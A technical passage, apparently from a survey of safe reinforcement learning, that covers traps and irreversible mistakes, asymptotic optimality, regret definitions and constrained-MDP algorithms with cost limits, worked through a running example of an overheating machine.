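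$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $V^*$ is the best value attainable after the same history $h_{<t}$.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven" about the agent's true environment, meaning that no course of action brings the value arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1 in the long run. High rewards are still allowed. Cohen and colleagues then argue as follows.

1. Take any recognisable situation that keeps recurring and any course of action that a program could carry out, such as jumping whenever the agent is on a bridge. Suppose the agent does this only ten times in its whole existence.
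2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh jump and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. It is computable too, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it.
3. The agent never jumps an eleventh time, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts in the same way.
4. In the second environment, jumping has a value of 1 every time the agent is on a bridge. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
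5. The agent must therefore jump infinitely often, and the same goes for every other course of action in every recurring situation. (Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer courses of action by induction.)
6. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it survives $n$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero. At a risk of one in a thousand, it survives 10,000 attempts with a probability below 0.005%.

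The agent can avoid destruction only if recognisable opportunities to destroy itself stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because anything that can act freely in the real world can usually destroy itself. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. A similar result holds for weak asymptotic optimality, which only requires the gap between the agent's performance and optimal performance to vanish on average over time. For the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem holds even without the No Heaven assumption.

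An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave open a question like the one that one of the three researchers recalls from childhood, which was whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly. The child thought it unlikely and never tried, but was bothered that the question would stay open and that not flying might mean missing out on something enormously valuable.

### How much the theorem proves

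The theorem concerns agents with no prior knowledge, so it covers every computable environment, including absurd ones such as a world where the eleventh jump from a bridge brings eternal reward. A robot designer does not need the robot to do well in such worlds, and if the designer rules them out, the argument fails at its second step. But ruling them out requires prior knowledge, which these agents lack. The Heaven or Hell problem also needs only two possible worlds, and neither would seem absurd to someone facing an unlabelled lever.

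A second objection is that an agent can count as "incapacitated" under the theorem without having lost anything. This is true of a chess program that has no means of destroying itself, and of any agent in a harmless environment. The result is alarming only where the agent repeatedly faces possible destruction. It also gives no timescale, so an engineer cannot use it to judge whether a machine will last for its intended twenty years.

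The No Heaven assumption may also fail. A designer could give the agent near-maximal reward forever, and an agent built to recognise this could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues accept the point but note that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy.

The most useful response is to give up asymptotic optimality. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may decide that an experiment is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues show this with an agent whose familiar action always yields a reward of 0.5. A second action yields 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start, because one trial raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the date will never come,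 so another trial is no longer worthwhile and the agent will not find out if the date does come later.

### What remains of Bayes-optimality

A *Bayes-optimal* agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. This goal is well defined even where traps exist, but pursuing it there no longer guarantees that the agent will learn.

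Suppose the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem gives probability $w$ to world A. Its best choice is the action that is more likely to lead to Heaven, and its regret, averaged over the prior, is then:

$$\min(w,\,1-w)\,(T-1)$$

An agent that is 90% sure which world it is in loses an average of 0.1 per step, and this never improves. A prior is learnable if some policy's average regret per step goes to zero as the horizon grows. The Heaven or Hell prior is unlearnable unless the agent is already certain which world it is in. Kosoy makes the same point about discounted reward as the discount factor approaches 1, and notes that the problem can arise even with a finite set of possible environments.

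Some priors that include traps are learnable. For example, the agent can choose correctly if it can first read a gauge that reliably shows what the lever does. This works only if the agent already knows from its prior that reading the gauge is safe and how the reading relates to the lever.

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent learns whenever learning is possible. Suppose some single policy's shortfall per step tends to zero in every environment the prior allows. Then the prior-weighted average of those shortfalls also tends to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted average of any policy, so its average tends to zero too. Its shortfall in an environment with prior probability $w$ is at most that average divided by $w$, so that shortfall also tends to zero. A single policy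 whose shortfall tends to zero in every environment exists for ergodic MDPs but not for the two worlds of Heaven or Hell, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

The agent's safety then depends on its prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an unlucky or malicious choice of prior makes a Bayes-optimal agent misbehave drastically. If the machine's designer wrongly gives a 90% probability to the lever being an upgrade, the agent pulls it at once and breaks the machine, even though it is acting Bayes-optimally. Leike also examined *Pareto optimality*, a criterion that does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy, including the most reckless, is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments.

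### When some states cannot be reached

An MDP may fail to be communicating even without traps, because designers often include states that the agent can never reach. In the video game Breakout, for example, the screen could show a wall with a hole only in its middle, but no sequence of moves produces that from an intact wall. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) examines how such states affect optimistic algorithms. UCRL2 assumes that a state it has never visited gives the maximum reward and that some untested route may lead there. If no route exists, it keeps searching, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

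Their algorithm, TUCRL, limits the search. It separates the states it has visited from those it has not. Once it has taken an action in a given state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$ without reaching an unvisited state, it assumes that this action never leads to one. With three states and three actions, that means about 333 attempts after a million steps. The threshold rises with time, so TUCRL later reconsiders routes it had ruled out. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

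$$D_C\sqrt{\Gamma_C\,S_C\,A\,T}\;+\;D_C^2\,S^3A,$$

where $S_C$ counts the states that the agent can reach, $D_C$ is the diameter among them, and $\Gamma_C$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Unreachable states no longer make the bound infinite. They appear only in the second term, which covers an early phase and does not grow in proportion to $T$.

In a simulated taxi problem where 100 of the 500 states were unreachable, UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned. When Fruit and colleagues removed the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

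TUCRL can never determine for certain whether a state is reachable. Fruit and colleagues construct a problem in which one action earns 0.5 per step and another earns nothing but leads, with unknown probability $\varepsilon$, to a state where the agent can earn 1 per step. Every attempt to reach that state loses reward if $\varepsilon$ is zero, but an agent that gives up early loses far more if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. They prove that no algorithm can both find the better state in reasonable time whenever it is reachable and keep regret growth logarithmic when it is not. In their experiments, TUCRL's regret jumped at longer and longer intervals as it tried again to reach the state.

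An agent can make repeated attempts only if it can return from them. Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as the first algorithm to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but they assume that the agent starts inside a communicating set of states. In the multichain version, this means that from every state the agent can reach, some policy leads back to the start, which rules out traps. The machine with "overdrive" does not meet this condition, and TUCRL would break it as UCRL2 does. The assumption holds where each run begins from a reset distribution, as in the taxi problem, but an agent in one unbroken run cannot check it without risking a trap.

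### Regret that forgives past mistakes

Another way to obtain a guarantee is to change what regret measures. The *γ-regret* compares each reward with the best discounted value available from the state the agent is in at that moment:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\gamma(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big((1-\gamma)\,V^*_\gamma(s_t)-r_t\Big)$$

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that γ-regret allows sublinear bounds without any assumption about which states are reachable. In the Heaven or Hell problem with a discount factor of 0.99, the best normalised value in the first state is 0.99 and the agent earns 0, so its γ-regret after one step is 0.99. From then on, the agent earns the most it can in the state it reached, which is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, so its γ-regret stays at 0.99 forever in either case. Its ordinary regret after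 a million steps is 0 in Heaven and 999,999 in Hell.

Zamir and colleagues show that in a communicating MDP, a suitable bound on γ-regret leads to an optimal bound on ordinary regret, and their algorithm relies on this. Other work also uses γ-regret, including *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (2026), which studies agents that can see several steps of upcoming transitions. A low γ-regret is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence that the agent did no lasting damage.

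*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defends a similar way of scoring, in which the fatal choice counts as one wrong decision instead of the loss of all later reward. This is arguably a fairer judgement of the agent's reasoning, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. But it doesn't measure how much reward was lost, which matters to the owner of a broken machine whether or not anyone was to blame. Some definitions of regret for episodic learning also omit this loss. Kosoy describes one that compares policies only within the current episode and takes the outcome of earlier episodes as given, so a trap entered in an earlier episode no longer counts.

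*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by starting the agent and the reference policy in the same state and then letting each follow its own path. A mistake then counts against the agent for as long as its effects last.

### What an agent must be given

Plaut and colleagues sort the theory by how it deals with Heaven or Hell, and find three kinds of assumption.

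The most common assumption is that every error is recoverable, because the MDP is communicating or the agent is periodically reset. Plaut and colleagues also place γ-regret and asymptotic optimality in this group, since these standards do not penalize errors that the agent cannot undo. Unlike a reset, however, adopting one of these standards does not repair a damaged machine. Leike proved that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

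Other researchers give the agent knowledge in advance. The agent may know exactly which actions are catastrophic, or may start with a policy that is safe throughout. In Heaven or Hell, this means starting with a correct label on one of the two actions. An agent that already knows enough about the transitions may also be able to work out which states it can safely return from.

The remaining option is outside help, usually from a mentor the agent can ask what to do. One correct answer before the first step solves Heaven or Hell. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility applies to their own agent too, and that the agent needs the mentor to make the first choice safely.

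Kosoy argues that requiring prior knowledge is less demanding than it sounds, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm. Someone can write it down as a formal specification, or a person can stay involved while the agent learns. Kosoy finds the second option especially attractive because much of what people know is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise.

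## What changes when transitions, rewards or costs are known?

An agent that knows the transition, reward and cost functions has nothing to explore, because it can compute the best policy within the cost limit before acting. We can then treat one function at a time as unknown to find out which kinds of ignorance make exploration dangerous.

### Planning with full knowledge

The calculation uses the *occupancy measure*, which is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

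$$y(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

A policy's gain is the sum of $r(s,a)\,y(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and its average cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $y$, so the agent can search over time shares instead of policies. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard linear program, which for one cost is:

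$$\max_{y\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,y(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}$$

$$\sum_{a} y(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s,a)\;\text{ for every } s',\qquad \sum_{s,a}y(s,a)=1,\qquad \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,y(s,a)\le\ell$$

The first condition makes the agent leave each state as often as it arrives there. The second makes the shares add up to 1, and the third limits the average cost. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y(s,a)/\sum_{a'}y(s,a')$.

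On the two-state machine, only "fast" leads to Hot, and it does so half the time, so the machine spends half as much time in Hot as it does running fast. If time in Hot is limited to 0.2, the machine can run fast 0.4 of the time, which leaves 0.4 for running slow. This is the coin-tossing policy from earlier, which earns $0.4\times 0.4+0.4\times 1=0.56$ per step.

This method is exact for unichain MDPs, in which every policy settles into a single set of states. According to *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020), the resulting policy in these MDPs is optimal even among policies that use the whole history, and its averages do not depend on the starting state. The machine is unichain because the policy of always running slow settles in Cool and every other policy keeps visiting both states.

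A policy that changes over time may have no long-run shares. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles this by allowing the shares to have a set of limits instead of one. Suppose the agent runs slow for 10 steps, fast for 100, slow for 1,000 and so on, with each stretch ten times as long as the last. Its average cost keeps swinging between about 0.03 and 0.30, so whether it appears to meet the cost limit of 0.2 depends on when we check.

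### Why the best policy tosses a coin

Some deterministic policy is always optimal when there is no limit. Under a limit of 0.2, the only deterministic policy allowed is to always run slow, and choosing the speed by coin toss in Cool earns 0.16 more per step than that.

The agent could do equally well without flipping a coin if it remembered its last choice in Cool. Alternating between slow and fast on successive visits produces the same time shares. Randomisation is necessary only for stationary policies, which choose using the current state alone.

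A third method is to toss the coin once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* studies agents that draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it forever, and notes that the best such random choice needs at most two policies. In the machine example, the agent picks "always fast" with probability 0.6 and "always slow" otherwise. The expected average cost is 0.2 and the expected reward is 0.56, as before. But in 60% of runs the machine overheats one step in three forever, and in the others it never overheats in the long run. A limit on the expected average cost permits this, so it doesn't protect someone who owns a single machine from frequent overheating.

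*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) found that, in multichain MDPs, a limit on expected time shares can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to remain optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. A limit on the time shares in each individual run avoids this problem.

### The price of a limit

If the limit on the machine rises from 0.2 to 0.21, the agent can spend 0.01 more of its time Hot, 0.02 more running fast and 0.03 less running slow. Its reward rises by $0.02-0.4\times0.03=0.008$ per step, or 0.8 for each unit of extra cost allowed. This rate is the *dual multiplier*, written $\lambda$. It is 0.8 for any limit between 0 and 1/3. Above 1/3 it is zero, because an agent that always runs fast meets the limit.

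With the right price, an ordinary problem without a limit has the same best value as the constrained one. The agent pays $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and receives a refund for the allowance, so the value of a policy with gain $g^\pi$ and average cost $C^\pi$ is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=g^\pi-\lambda\,(C^\pi-\ell)$$

With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.8, always running slow has value $0.4+0.16=0.56$. Always running fast has value $2/3-0.8\,(1/3-0.2)$, which is also 0.56. Every mixture of the two has this value too, so policies that meet the limit tie with policies that break it. At 0.79 the best policy is always fast, and at 0.81 it is always slow, so no multiplier makes the coin-tossing policy the only optimal one.

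*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third location between them. The best policy moves at random and spends a third of its time in each place, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards makes an agent learn it. The paper's method keeps adjusting the weights while the agent runs, raising a requirement's weight whenever the agent falls short of it. The agent then meets the requirements in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, even if no policy it used along the way would do so on its own. On the machine, such an agent would keep switching between always fast and always slow as the weight moved above and below 0.8.

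An algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ needs an upper bound on its optimal value. The Slater condition provides one by assuming that some policy satisfies the constraint with a positive margin. In the machine example, always running slow has a margin of 0.2, so its Lagrangian value (reward plus $\lambda$ times the margin) is $0.4+0.2\lambda$. At the optimal $\lambda$, no policy has a Lagrangian value above 0.56, so the optimal $\lambda$ is at most 0.8. If the learner has only the margin and the fact that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is looser, at $1/0.2=5$.

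When the limit is 0, no policy can stay strictly below it, so the Slater condition fails. Any Lagrange multiplier of 0.8 or more then works for the machine, and the condition gives no upper bound on the multiplier. Theorems that rely on the Slater condition therefore do not apply to the rule that the machine must never overheat.

A small margin also increases the amount of data needed for learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* considers a learner that knows the rewards and costs and samples transitions from a simulator. Requiring the final policy to meet the limit exactly rather than approximately multiplies the data needed by $1/\zeta^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\zeta$ is a known lower bound on the margin. This factor is 25 when $\zeta = 0.2$ and 10,000 when $\zeta = 0.01$.

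### Two rooms and no best policy

Even when transitions, rewards and costs are all known, a best stationary policy may not exist. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* gives an example with two rooms, restated here in terms of costs. Each step spent staying in the first room gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while staying in the second gives no reward and no cost. Moving between rooms gives no reward and a cost of 1. The average cost may not exceed 0.5.

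The ideal is to spend half the time in each room and never move, which is impossible. An agent can get close by moving rarely. If it leaves the quiet room with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per step and leaves the paying room with probability $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, its average cost is exactly 0.5 and its average reward is:

$$\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The average reward is 0.39 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 0.49 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 0.499 for $\varepsilon=0.001$. It keeps rising toward 0.5 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but no stationary policy attains 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0$, an agent that starts in the quiet room stays there and earns nothing.

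The linear program attains it by assigning half the time to each room and none to moving between them. Under the policy derived from that solution, the agent stays wherever it is. If it starts in the rewarding room, its average cost is 1, twice the limit. The program fails here because the two-room problem is communicating but not unichain, since an agent that never moves can settle in either room.

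*On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005), which inspired this example, solves it with a policy that changes over time. The agent spends one step in one room, two in the other, then three, four and so on. It switches rooms only about 1,400 times in the first million steps, and its average reward and cost both approach 0.5. More generally, the paper proves that in a weakly communicating MDP, for any time shares the linear program allows, some policy achieves them, though it may not be stationary. The program's value is therefore still correct, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* proves that a correct Lagrange multiplier exists too.

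With traps, even the value from the linear program can be wrong. The program doesn't include the starting state, so it still gives 0.56 for a machine that is already Broken, whose true value is 0. Mannor and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with two disconnected states, where the program's solution can split time between the states in any proportion although the agent can never leave the one it starts in. Some methods do handle the multichain case. For example, *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* constructs a solution that follows one stationary policy and switches to a second at a random time. All such methods require the transition function, so they only help an agent that already knows where the traps are.

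### When the reward is unknown

Suppose the agent knows the transitions and costs of a unichain MDP but not the rewards. The conditions of the linear program contain no rewards, so the agent can still calculate every policy's average cost and reject any policy over the limit. It can safely be optimistic about the rewards of the remaining policies. For example, if it has not yet tried running slow and assumes that this earns 1, it runs slow all the time and earns 0.4 instead of 0.56 until it corrects the estimate, but its average cost stays within the limit.

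This argument covers only harm that the cost function measures. In the machine example, an agent that knows the transitions knows that "overdrive" is irreversible. But if the agent is optimistic and doesn't know what a Broken machine earns, and being Broken has no cost, it will still break the machine in the hope of earning 1 per step forever. Optimism about rewards is therefore safe only if the agent can return from whatever it tries, or if the cost function rules out the traps.

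### When the cost is unknown

An agent that is optimistic about costs assumes that an unfamiliar state is harmless, so it discovers any harm by causing it. Under a limit on average cost, it may be able to offset that harm with lower costs later. But if every policy it uses must respect the limit, it has to assume that an unfamiliar state has the highest cost consistent with what it knows.

Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, does this for an agent that knows the transitions but neither the rewards nor the costs, such as a Mars rover that knows how it moves but not how hazardous each place is. For every state and action, C-UCRL adds the same error margin to the average observed reward and the average observed cost, then solves the linear program with these higher values. The margin makes an action more attractive by raising its estimated reward, but also makes it harder to fit within the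 cost limit.

For the machine, the margin is about 0.13 if the allowed failure probability is 5% and every state-action pair has been observed 1,000 times by step 10,000. C-UCRL then treats each step in Cool as having a cost of 0.13 instead of 0, so it allows the machine to be Hot only 8% of the time and earns 0.46 instead of 0.56. As the margin shrinks, the policy approaches the best one while staying within the cost limit.

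Error in the costs and error in the rewards reduce performance by different amounts. Zheng and Ratliff bound the loss per step by

$$\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\lVert\varepsilon_c\rVert_1+\lVert\varepsilon_r\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\varepsilon_c\rVert_1$ and $\lVert\varepsilon_r\rVert_1$ are the sums of the error margins for costs and rewards. The best policy earns $\alpha$ more and costs $\beta$ more than some policy that already passes the pessimistic test. If that policy is always running slow, $\alpha/\beta$ is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8, which is the price of the limit again. The more valuable the last unit of allowed cost, the more the agent loses by being unsure how much it is using.

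While the margin is above 0.2, even always running slow appears to break the limit, so the linear program has no solution. C-UCRL therefore begins with a baseline policy already known to be safe and returns to it for a fixed number of steps in every round. Later rounds are longer, so the baseline takes up a shrinking share of the run. With high probability, every policy C-UCRL uses has a long-run average cost within the limit, and the algorithm's regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. In a small test with two actions, the best policy takes the more rewarding action 75% of the time, and C-UCRL's average use of that action never exceeded 75%.

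The regret bound also requires the baseline to keep trying every action in every state. Always running slow is the most obviously safe policy for the machine, but it doesn't meet this requirement. A baseline that runs fast in 10% of Cool steps does meet it, at an average cost of about 0.05, but somebody has to know in advance that this is safe. No baseline can meet the requirement on a machine with "overdrive".

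### When the transitions are unknown

An agent that is unsure of the transitions is unsure of both the reward and the safety of every plan. Knowing that a Hot machine incurs a cost of 1 does not help an agent that doesn't know which actions make the machine Hot. Suppose the agent knows all the rewards and costs but has to estimate the probability that "fast" overheats the machine, and the true probability is 0.5.

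| Estimated probability | Share of Cool steps run fast | True average cost | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.238 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.560 |
| 0.6 | 0.417 | 0.172 | 0.538 |

An agent whose estimate is too low exceeds the cost limit while believing that it meets the limit exactly. If the evidence allows any value from 0.4 to 0.6, being optimistic about reward means using 0.4 and being pessimistic about cost means using 0.6, so the agent has to use two different estimates for the same action.

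Errors about transitions can also matter more than errors about costs or rewards, because they affect every later step. Yu and colleagues note that the effect of transition errors depends on how much the value varies between states. In a unichain MDP, if the agent's model assigns at most probability $\delta$ to the wrong next states, its estimate of a policy's average reward is off by at most $\delta$ times the span of the bias. This bound is small for the machine, but no such bound holds when there is a trap nearby.

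A learner can keep its cost within a limit when both transitions and costs are unknown, but the known methods start from a safe policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies episodic tasks in which the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode. Its method calculates a worst-case cost for each candidate policy from the highest plausible cost of each action and the highest plausible probability of taking it. It then randomly chooses either the safe policy or the candidate for the whole episode, with probabilities that make the worst-case expected cost equal to the limit. If the limit is 0.2 per step, the safe policy has zero cost and the candidate's worst case is 0.6, it runs the candidate in one episode out of three on average. The agent can therefore collect data about a policy before knowing whether it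 is safe.

The starting safe policy needs a known margin $d$, and regret after $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{T}/\rho+1/(d\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest margin of any policy. Zuo and Stradi proved that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The second term does not depend on $T$, so a barely safe starting policy causes only a one-time loss while the agent finds a safer one. But the agent tries every candidate from a fresh start, so the guarantee relies on resets.

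### What each kind of knowledge makes possible

The table summarises the possible guarantees in each case. It includes *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), which studies agents that know exactly how they move but not where the hazards are.

| Known in advance | To be learned | What can be guaranteed | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
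| Transitions, rewards, costs | Nothing | The best reward within the limit, with no exploration | Unichain MDP |
| Transitions, costs | Rewards | Every policy used meets the limit, and only reward is lost | Unichain MDP |
| Transitions | Rewards, costs | Every policy used meets the limit with high probability; regret of order $T^{3/4}$ (Zheng and Ratliff) | A safe baseline that tries every action |
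| Deterministic transitions | Rewards, hazards | The agent visits only safe states with high probability (Wachi and Sui) | A safe starting area; similar places are similarly safe |
| Rewards, costs | Transitions | Regret and violation both of order $\sqrt{T}$ (Yu and colleagues) | Weakly communicating MDP; known Slater margin; an optimal stationary policy exists |
| A strictly safe policy | Transitions, rewards, costs | Every episode meets the limit in expectation, with high probability (Zuo and Stradi) | Resets |
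| Nothing | Everything | No useful bound on regret if there may be traps | None |

Partial knowledge can also be enough for some purposes. An agent that knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, can tell that "overdrive" might break the machine.

Many papers assume that rewards and costs are known and only transitions must be learned. The usual justification is that rewards are easier to learn. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), which deals with discounted reward, notes that knowing the rewards and costs does not change the leading terms in the amount of data needed. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* reports that unknown rewards and costs would change its bounds only by constant factors.

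That is a good argument about learning speed but a weaker one about safety. An agent that knows the cost of Hot can plan to avoid it from the first step, while one that doesn't must either overheat the machine to learn the cost or start from a policy that someone else has checked. Assuming that costs are known also means assuming that a person has already listed every harm that matters and put a number on it.

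These differences are easy to overlook when comparing algorithms. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests several, including C-UCRL, which knows the transitions, and UCRL-CMDP, which knows the rewards. It modifies all of them to learn everything, so that the comparison is fair. C-UCRL's safety theorem assumes known transitions, so it does not cover the modified version.

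## How does an agent learn while keeping its average harm below a limit?

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent stays within a cost limit from the first step if the agent has to learn the transitions and starts without a safe policy. Some algorithms do guarantee that the total excess stays small. They apply to one unbroken run, and most assume that the agent knows the rewards, the costs and the limit. Each has a bound on regret, measured here against the best stationary policy within the limit $\ell$, and a bound on violation, the total cost minus what the limit allows. If both bounds grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, any loss of reward or excess cost per step shrinks towards zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation below the order of $\sqrt T$ in every MDP. Much of the research aims to reach that rate with weaker assumptions and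 manageable computation.

### What a small violation permits

An agent can do too much harm for a long time and still end with no violation, because steps below the limit cancel steps above it. Suppose the limit is 0.2, and an agent always runs the machine fast for 600,000 steps and then always runs it slow for 400,000. The machine is Hot for a third of the fast steps, or 200,000, which is the most the limit allows over the full million. The agent earns a reward of 400,000 from the fast steps and 160,000 from the slow ones, as much as the best policy within the limit. Its regret and violation are both zero, although it did harm at 1.67 times the permitted rate for the first 600,000 steps.

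*Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) defines the violation more strictly, adding up only the amounts above the limit. On the machine, no algorithm could keep both this total and its regret small. The coin-tossing policy exceeds the limit by 0.8 in one step out of five, and the other four steps don't offset this, so its total grows by 0.16 per step. An agent that always runs slow avoids this, but its regret grows by 0.16 per step. The main steps of the proof bound the signed sum, so the guarantee is the same kind as the others.

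These results also assume the MDP is at least weakly communicating, which rules out traps. None of the theorems below covers a machine with "overdrive".

### Planning with favourable transitions

One of the two older methods extends the optimism of UCRL2 to problems with a cost limit. UCRL-CMDP, which Singh, Gupta and Shroff presented in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, repeats three steps in blocks of fixed length:

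1. Estimate every transition probability from the data so far, with an error margin.
2. Search all the transition functions within the margins, and all the time shares (occupancy measures) possible under each, for the combination that earns the most reward while meeting the cost limit.
3. Follow the resulting policy until the block ends.

The search can pick transition probabilities that make a plan look both more rewarding and less harmful. If the agent estimates that "fast" has a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of overheating the machine, it plans with 0.4, and its violation grows by about 38 every 1,000 steps until the margins narrow.

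The expected regret and violation of UCRL-CMDP grow as $T^{2/3}$. The proof requires conditions close to ergodicity, under which the agent keeps collecting data about every state whatever policy it follows. The search is also slow because it involves multiplying an unknown time share by an unknown transition probability. For this reason, Provodin and colleagues ran the algorithm only on the smallest of their three test problems. Yu and colleagues point out that the search becomes a linear program if the planner chooses a time share for each combination of state, action and next state.

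*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) extended the approach to weakly communicating MDPs. The main obstacle was bounding the span in the model the agent plans with, which is needed for a regret bound. Without a cost limit, the diameter $D$ bounds the span, because an optimistic planner that could gain more than $D$ by being in another state would plan to go there. With a cost limit, this argument fails because going there may exceed the limit. Chen and colleagues found that two 2021 papers by Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal relied on this argument despite having a cost limit, and concluded that their results appeared to be wrong. Yu and colleagues list the 2022 papers by Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal as covering only ergodic MDPs.

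Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by planning only $H$ steps ahead. The agent plans from its current state as if the run ended after $H$ steps, follows the plan, and then plans again from the state it has reached, without a reset. The plan assigns a probability to each combination of step, state, action and next state, so an ordinary linear program can find it. Its total cost is allowed to reach $H\ell$ plus the span of the cost bias, because even the best policy can exceed $H\ell$ when the $H$ steps start in a bad state.

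Each block of $H$ steps can lose up to a span in reward and exceed the limit by up to a span in cost, so this loss grows with the number of blocks, $T/H$. Longer blocks reduce it but magnify the errors in the estimated transitions, which add a loss of order $\sqrt{HT}$. The two losses are of the same order when $H$ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which makes regret and violation both of order $T^{2/3}$.

For a million steps on the machine, this rule gives 20,000 blocks of 50 steps. The cost bias of the coin-tossing policy has a span of 0.8, so the total cost allowed in each block is 10.8 instead of 10. The agent therefore plans for an average cost of 0.216 per step, and the extra allowances add up to 16,000 over the run.

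A variant restricts the search to plans whose values have a bounded span. Estimation errors then no longer grow with the length of the block, so the agent can use blocks of order $\sqrt T$, and both bounds improve to $\sqrt T$. But the restriction makes the set of possible plans non-convex, and nobody knows an efficient way to search it. Both versions also require the spans of the best policy as input.

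### Adjusting a price on cost

The other older method, primal-dual learning, adjusts the price $\lambda$ on cost while the agent learns, raising it when the cost is too high and lowering it when there is room to spare. Chen and colleagues give a version for ergodic MDPs:

1. Follow the current policy for a block of steps.
2. Use the recorded steps to estimate how good each action is in each state at the current price.
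3. Shift some probability towards the better actions, leaving every action a probability of at least $1/T$.
4. Add the block's average cost to $\lambda$ and subtract a target slightly below the limit, keeping $\lambda$ between zero and a fixed maximum.

The agent changes its policy gradually, using estimates of how the current policy performs, so it does not need to control the span in an optimistic model. Regret grows as $\sqrt T$. The bound on violation does not grow with $T$, because the agent aims slightly below the limit, which eventually offsets the early harm above it.

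To set the block length, the designer needs to know how quickly the effect of the starting state fades under every policy, and how rarely any policy can visit a state. For the machine with a worse cooling system, which overheats one time in ten even on "slow", the formula gives blocks of about 210,000 steps, so the agent would use fewer than five policies in a million steps. The designer also needs to know the Slater margin. The algorithm does not cover the original machine, which is not ergodic.

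### Planning with a sampled model

Posterior sampling replaces the search for a favourable model with a random draw. The agent starts with a prior over transition functions and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each block, it draws one transition function from the current distribution and solves the linear program as if that function were correct. While the agent is uncertain, the draws differ widely, so it tries different policies. As data accumulate, the draws concentrate near the true transition function. One draw and one linear program per block require far less computation than a search over all plausible models.

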